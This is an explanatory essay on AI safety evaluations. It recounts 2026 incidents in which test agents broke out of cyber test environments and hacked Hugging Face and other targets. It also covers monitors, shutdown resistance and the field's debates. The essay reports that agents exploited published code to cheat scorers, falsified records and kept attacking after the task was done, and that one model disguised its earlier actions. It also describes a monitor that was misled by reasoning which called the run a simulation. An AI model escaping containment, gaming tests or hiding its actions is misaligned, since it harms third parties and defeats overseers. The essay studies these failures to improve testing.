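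According to OpenAI, AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

The choice of tasks contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

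OpenAI also missed several warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

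OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The version it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Outsiders haven't checked OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

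### Ability, tendency or poor containment

The OpenAI incident is strong evidence of ability, since the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that other companies use. Anthropic's incidents are much weaker evidence because, the company says, Claude used basic techniques against poorly protected systems.

Poor containment explains how the models reached real targets, but not why a model attacks a real company once it can. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and Anthropic had left it open by mistake, so in those cases the models didn't have to escape containment. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened in properly isolated environments.

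In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement in September and called the behaviour misaligned. The faults it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

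The main evidence came from rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the information they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

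In July, Anthropic was somewhat optimistic because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped again only about 5% of the time, so the original outcome was probably luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than normal. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

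Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, and in a later experiment, using more of them reduced biased reasoning.

These incidents are good evidence that models tend to overstep, at least when they have been ordered to attack something and can't find a permitted solution. They are weaker evidence about everyday use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. In AISI's test, however, Mythos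 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

Overstepping can also make the measurements unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications that agents had made to test ways of fooling the automated scorer. Testers who rely on such records may misjudge what a model can do and how it did it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

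### Safer tests and less realism

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It later resumed them under new rules, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also asks outside testers to follow when they work with unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run tests without internet access by default.
- Before testing, have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision.
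- Confirm that every challenge has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are off limits, and phrase this as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI paused some training and strengthened isolation. For its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

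These rules make tests less like real attacks. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model without internet access may do worse in a test than it would if an attacker were using it. The loss isn't always large, since two models solved the Zero Energy range without internet access. Testers can also offer limited access, but OpenAI's shared software service was meant to do that, and it became the route out of the test environment.

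Some of the hardest tests can't meet the requirement for a known solution. Specialists hadn't found a complete route through Zero Energy before the models did, and tests that ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software can't guarantee that any exist. Dropping all such tasks would remove the ones most likely to show that a model has surpassed human experts. An explicit list of forbidden targets may also make it more obvious to a model that it is being tested.

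Live monitors can stop a harmless run by mistake, which would lower the score, and they can miss harmful ones. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the run as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat it as one too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but it built them after the incidents.

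AISI has since tested for unsanctioned attacks in simulations, where no outsider can get hurt. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations are safer than tests with an open connection, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

### Attacks on the testers

Testers with access to unreleased models or private data are attractive targets for thieves, and giving outsiders more access creates more people and systems to attack. A report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that arrangements for outside evaluators' access vary enormously and have no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

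METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. Its first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that AI agents had hacked third parties.

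### Publishing tests and results

A detailed test of weapons knowledge can show attackers which steps matter and give them correct answers, and its results can show them which model to use. Testers therefore withhold some material, as with the Virology Capabilities Test and AISI's private chemistry and biology questions. Withholding it will offer less protection if coding agents can work out the missing details, a possibility AISI has tested with biology software.

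Publishing ExploitGym's paper and code caused a different problem. Once the agents were online, they used both to work out correct answers without solving the tasks. They also read that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, but because the agents expected one, many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed. Keeping the paper and code secret would have given the agents less to work with, though those with impossible tasks might still have looked for a way to cheat.

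The summer's events are also a strong argument for openness. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched its records in July, and Anthropic's victims might never have learned of the break-ins. Anthropic later used OpenAI's account to build a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating did so in 38% of runs. That result helps other developers decide what to fix in training.

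Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the companies of advertising their models' power. AISI, which has no model to sell, reported similar behaviour, so publicity is an unlikely explanation for the incidents themselves. Published evidence also lets outsiders question a developer's interpretation, and Anthropic had to revise its interpretation within six weeks. Anthropic released a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 case but withheld other transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

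Much of this benefit comes from facts that are of little use to an attacker, such as how the set-up failed, who was affected and how long detection took. Technical details are riskier, but delaying their publication can reduce the danger. OpenAI reported one of the flaws to the software's maker in early July, seven weeks before it published its full report. Before publishing, AISI worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

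## How evaluations changed safety research

In 2014, safety researchers worked with definitions, proofs and scenarios because the systems they worried about did not exist. Since 2023, many researchers have tested existing models instead. They also have incidents to study, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where investigators could read the agents' messages and estimate how many had joined in.

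### From an argument to a score

One of the oldest claims in AI safety research is that an advanced AI system would acquire resources and resist being shut down, whatever its goal. Omohundro argued for this using the example of a chess-playing robot, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares later proved a version of the claim about resources. They did not specify which systems would do this, when, or how often they would succeed.

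In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes explained how to turn a claim like this into a test. Evaluators ask what properties a model would need to carry out the threat, and what they would see if it had them. They then use the answers to set a specific test or threshold.

A model could avoid being shut down by copying itself somewhere its developer can't reach. Testers can turn this into a task, such as Barnes's example of giving the model a credit card and asking it to set up a server running a copy of itself.

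| Stage | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | An advanced system would seek resources and resist shutdown | A flaw in the reasoning |
| Abilities | To survive a shutdown, a model must copy itself, pay for servers and keep running | An easier way to survive |
| Task | A model with these abilities could set up the server | A model that can replicate but fails the task |
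| Score | This model, with these tools, can't set up the server | One success |

A claim about an evaluation score is much narrower than the original argument, but a single run can refute it. In early 2023, ARC Evals found that GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication. By 2025, the best models completed more than half of AISI's simplified replication tasks. Barnes said that working through the details had made the danger feel much less speculative, because models could already do many of the basic steps.

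But the score measures what a system can do when asked, so it doesn't test Omohundro's claim about what a system would do. A model that sets up the server has followed an instruction, which is no sign that it would try to avoid being shut down. Shevlane and colleagues accordingly listed resistance to shutdown among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for, rather than among the dangerous capabilities.

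### What the field gained

A success rate is more precise than a judgement that something is plausible, but it describes a model only under the conditions tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark of software weaknesses on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

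Claims about existing models can also turn out to be wrong within months. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a METR researcher, said that the best models could do tasks of about two hours. METR had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019. Rein's best guess, held with very low confidence, was that models were now on a faster trend, with a doubling time of four months. Over the next 14 months, the two rates would give

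2 × 2^(14/7) = 8 hours and 2 × 2^(14/4) ≈ 23 hours.

In November 2026, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. By then it had changed its tasks and raised its estimate for GPT-5 to about 3.6 hours. From that starting point, the slower prediction is 14 hours and the faster one is 40. Measured in doublings, 27 hours is still closer to the faster prediction. Bostrom's 2014 takeover scenario contained no numbers that anyone could check this way.

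Rein changed his mind because of such data. He had been extremely sceptical that progress would follow any steady trend over time, because it seemed to depend on arbitrary decisions by companies.

Running evaluations also takes different people from those who wrote the early theory. MIRI's agenda was mostly work for mathematicians, while evaluators employ software engineers, security specialists and biologists, and pay people to attempt the tasks. Rein estimated that the human attempts at the main set of tasks in METR's first time-horizon study cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly a few hundred thousand. Creating the tasks was harder and cost more.

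Evaluation results are partly meant for governments. Shevlane and colleagues wanted people with little technical knowledge to understand some of the tests, and suggested showing policymakers videos or live demonstrations of worrying abilities. Open Philanthropy, in a call for funding proposals that closed in 2025, said that people who expect slow progress can support "if-then commitments", the promises developers attach to capability thresholds, as easily as people who expect fast progress. Carlsmith's argument is harder to agree on because readers have to put a probability on each of six premises about the future.

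Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI, who are sceptical of much else about evaluations, also think evaluations can give people a shared reference point for decisions. But Open Philanthropy worried that evaluations weren't mature enough for the role governments and companies expected them to play.

### What is still a matter of argument

Researchers still have to decide by argument which dangers to test for. Rein explained that METR concentrates on software, hacking and AI research partly because the catastrophes it worries about most depend on those skills. Open Philanthropy listed several abilities it wanted tests for, and would consider others only if applicants had a specific threat model in which the ability was necessary for a catastrophe. No test can establish that the list of threat models is complete. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as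 text might identify biological threats that no person has thought of.

Researchers also need an argument that links success at a task to danger in the world. Rein said METR would be much more concerned that AI was about to speed up its own development if time horizons reached about 40 hours, a working week, but added that "we don't really know". METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down had made him less sure of that figure. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would go from 27 hours to 40 in about two months, so the uncertainty about what 40 hours means is now a practical problem.

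When testing for replication, evaluators might treat a model's ability to set up a server as a warning that it will soon be able to survive by itself. This works only if the easier ability comes first, and early enough. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single cause could produce both abilities at once. If a new training method made agents much better at recovering from mistakes, the same generation might both pass the server task and survive unaided, so the warning would come too late.

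The assumption about intent has changed the least. ARC Evals thought it very plausible that AI systems would end up with goals at odds with a thriving civilisation, but it didn't test for this. It noted that a person could also give a system such a goal. An anonymous user had already connected ChatGPT to the internet, let it run code and told it to destroy humanity. A dangerous ability can therefore matter even if Omohundro was wrong about AI systems' goals. His argument is still needed to explain why a system would seize resources without being asked.

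*The limits of black box evaluations* argues that test results are unlikely to settle major disagreements about safety, because people interpret them using theories that they often don't state. If a model passes every replication task, a researcher who thinks that training on long tasks gives models lasting goals of their own may want to stop building larger models. Another, who thinks that models only follow instructions, may just want better security against thieves. More replication tests wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the score.

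### How much of the field has moved

Few figures on the shift exist, and most are rough guesses. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 people were doing technical AI safety research in 2022 and 600 in 2025. It lists three organisations under evaluations, all founded in 2023: AISI with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they make up about a sixth of the 2025 total. The three active groups listed under agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI used to do, have eight people in total. The paper lists MIRI's own technical work as ending in 2024 and counts MIRI as an advocacy organisation from then on.

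These numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, followed by what the author calls an intuitive guess. The technical list puts each company under a single heading, so it doesn't count the evaluation teams at OpenAI and Anthropic separately. The true share of people working on evaluations is therefore probably higher than a sixth.

Counts of papers can also overstate how much safety research has grown. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) contains about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. According to its *Methodology* page, the number rose partly because the reviewers looked harder. The same page says that work on evaluations had grown large enough to need its own top-level section.

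The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 183 entries in that section under 12 headings. The largest heading, with 57 entries, covers attempts to make models misbehave. Capability evaluations in general have 34 entries, autonomy has 13, weapons of mass destruction have 6 and self-replication has only 3. Deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance have 29 between them. A paper can appear more than once, and the review mostly leaves out misuse, which may be why it has so few entries on weapons.

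Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for evaluation funding. Open Philanthropy expected its grants for evaluation work in 2025 to range from $200,000 to $5 million each, and it had made an earlier call for tests of AI agents in November 2023. METR said in late 2025 that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The sceptical post *What's the deal with evals* describes funders as "particularly enchanted" with evaluations but gives no figures to support this.

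### The case against making evaluations a priority

#### Measuring danger doesn't reduce it

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a test protects people only if a bad result leads someone to act. The author knew of no company that had been forced to delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. The paper argues that evaluations are worth little until the law bans dangerous capabilities, and that they take people and money away from campaigning for such a law.

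The post's other main complaint is that evaluators let companies continue their research until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The author thinks companies should instead have to prove that their research won't kill everyone, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about nearly everything else.

Commenters replied that relevant laws do exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. One argued that a law is easier to pass if organisations that can run the tests already exist. Another compared AI with medicines. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, the United States began to require proof that new drugs were both safe and effective, and earlier regulation had helped make this possible.

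As of December 2026, the European Commission can restrict a model's sale, which weakens the complaint that test results have no legal force. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing alignment tests, though nobody outside the company forced it to.

The argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Barnes had wanted to put more of that burden on companies, which would argue in advance that their models would stay below the danger threshold, even with expected improvements in tools, and would face more frequent tests if they had underestimated progress. But this would still fall short of proof. Barnett and Thiergart think that current methods can't give strong assurance about a highly capable autonomous system, however thorough the testing. If they are right, a law that required proof of safety would in effect ban the most capable models. The post supports such a ban, while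 many evaluators want to make development safer as it continues, and better tests wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

A commenter on the post added that telling policymakers a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may make them complacent. Barnett and Thiergart answer that a test result can mark the latest point at which people must act, but is no reason to wait until then.

#### Evaluations can make models more dangerous

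Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluations could themselves create risks. Publishing a result could show that a new kind of attack is possible, which might encourage others to invest in it. People could train models on the test questions or copy the methods testers used to get the best performance. Testers might also deliberately train a model to be dangerous, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities. In the extreme case, a model could actually replicate itself during a badly run test of self-replication.

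When an interviewer asked Barnes about the problem in 2023, she said her team was setting up a safety oversight board and would have to convince it before running experiments. She was less concerned about experiments that added little to what others were already doing with the models. This argument is strong for programming and hacking, which companies have commercial reasons to improve anyway, but weaker for training a model to deceive people, because evaluators may be the main ones doing that. Barnes suggested using a harmless substitute there, such as training a model to hide snide remarks instead of dangerous plans.

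#### Safety scores may only measure general ability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with models' general abilities and with the computing power used to train them. They warned that companies could present gains in general ability as progress in safety, a practice they called "safetywashing".

This criticism applies less to dangerous-capability evaluations, because testers expect a model's score on a replication test to rise with its general ability and treat a high score as a sign of danger. But it still raises the question of whether a specialised test adds anything to a general one. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how the two kinds of test relate, partly because a cheap general test might show when an expensive specialised one was needed. It preferred tests of a specific danger, such as hacking, to tests of a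 more general skill, such as programming.

This criticism applies more strongly to alignment tests, since a more capable model may simply be better at working out what the testers want. Developers can also train a model to pass, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen designing cars to pass emissions tests. Even a developer that never trains on the tests will tend to keep training methods that produce passing models. Over many years, that could favour methods that produce deceptively aligned models.

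#### Attention moves away from alignment

If the best-known safety organisations spend their time measuring what models can do, fewer people may be working out how to give them good goals. Barnett and Thiergart say that researchers don't have even a theoretical way to establish whether a system is truly aligned, and that testing shouldn't be the main way to ensure safety.

The staff figures suggest that theory has declined but alignment research as a whole has not. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 120 people under interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, compared with 100 under evaluations. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on adjusting models' behaviour through training. Critics of that work may not count it as alignment research, because its usual justification assumes that serious deception is unlikely. Arb Research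 also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

### Testing what models would do

As models pass more capability tests, alignment becomes more important to the overall risk. The chance that a model causes a particular harm is roughly

P(it can) × P(it tries, if it can) × P(nothing stops it, if it tries).

Suppose protections would fail half the time, and experts' estimates of the chance that the model tries to cause harm range from 1% to 50%. If there is only a 2% chance that the model has the ability, the overall risk is between 0.01% and 0.5%. That is low even by the most worried expert's estimate, so the disagreement about intent hardly matters. If the model certainly has the ability, the risk is between 0.5% and 25%, and the same disagreement makes 50 times as much difference.

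METR planned to start work in 2026 on alignment-based arguments for safety and on tracking models' unintended behaviour over time. Break-ins during cyber tests that summer and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra made this work more urgent. Stein-Perlman has also highlighted Marcus Williams's report that an Astra model covertly underperforms on safety research tasks.

METR studied whether monitors can catch models that are trying to hide what they are doing. In its experiments, these models nearly always wrote their plan for evading the monitor in their reasoning, so monitors that could read the reasoning were highly effective. But a small model fine-tuned against a monitor based on GPT-4o learned to fool it.

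Testing for intent is harder than testing for ability. Some researchers use honeypots, situations in which a model seems able to do harm without anyone noticing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that although a honeypot can reveal misalignment, passing one doesn't establish that a model is aligned, because a sophisticated model may recognise the test.

Even bad behaviour can be hard to interpret. The research group Palisade has reported that models resist being shut down, and two Google DeepMind researchers have examined whether they do so out of self-preservation or because their instructions are ambiguous. A model may disable its off-switch so that it can finish its task, as Omohundro's chess robot would, or because it misunderstood which instruction took priority. Counting failed shutdowns doesn't distinguish between these causes, but testers can make the instructions clearer and see whether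 the resistance stops.

In 2023, Barnes also proposed a way to test alignment methods. Evaluators would train a model to plan deception in hidden reasoning while appearing friendly in its visible reasoning. They would then give the model to a company that could see and train only the visible reasoning, and ask the company to make the model friendly. If the hidden reasoning was still deceptive after this training, the company would know not to trust its method on other models.
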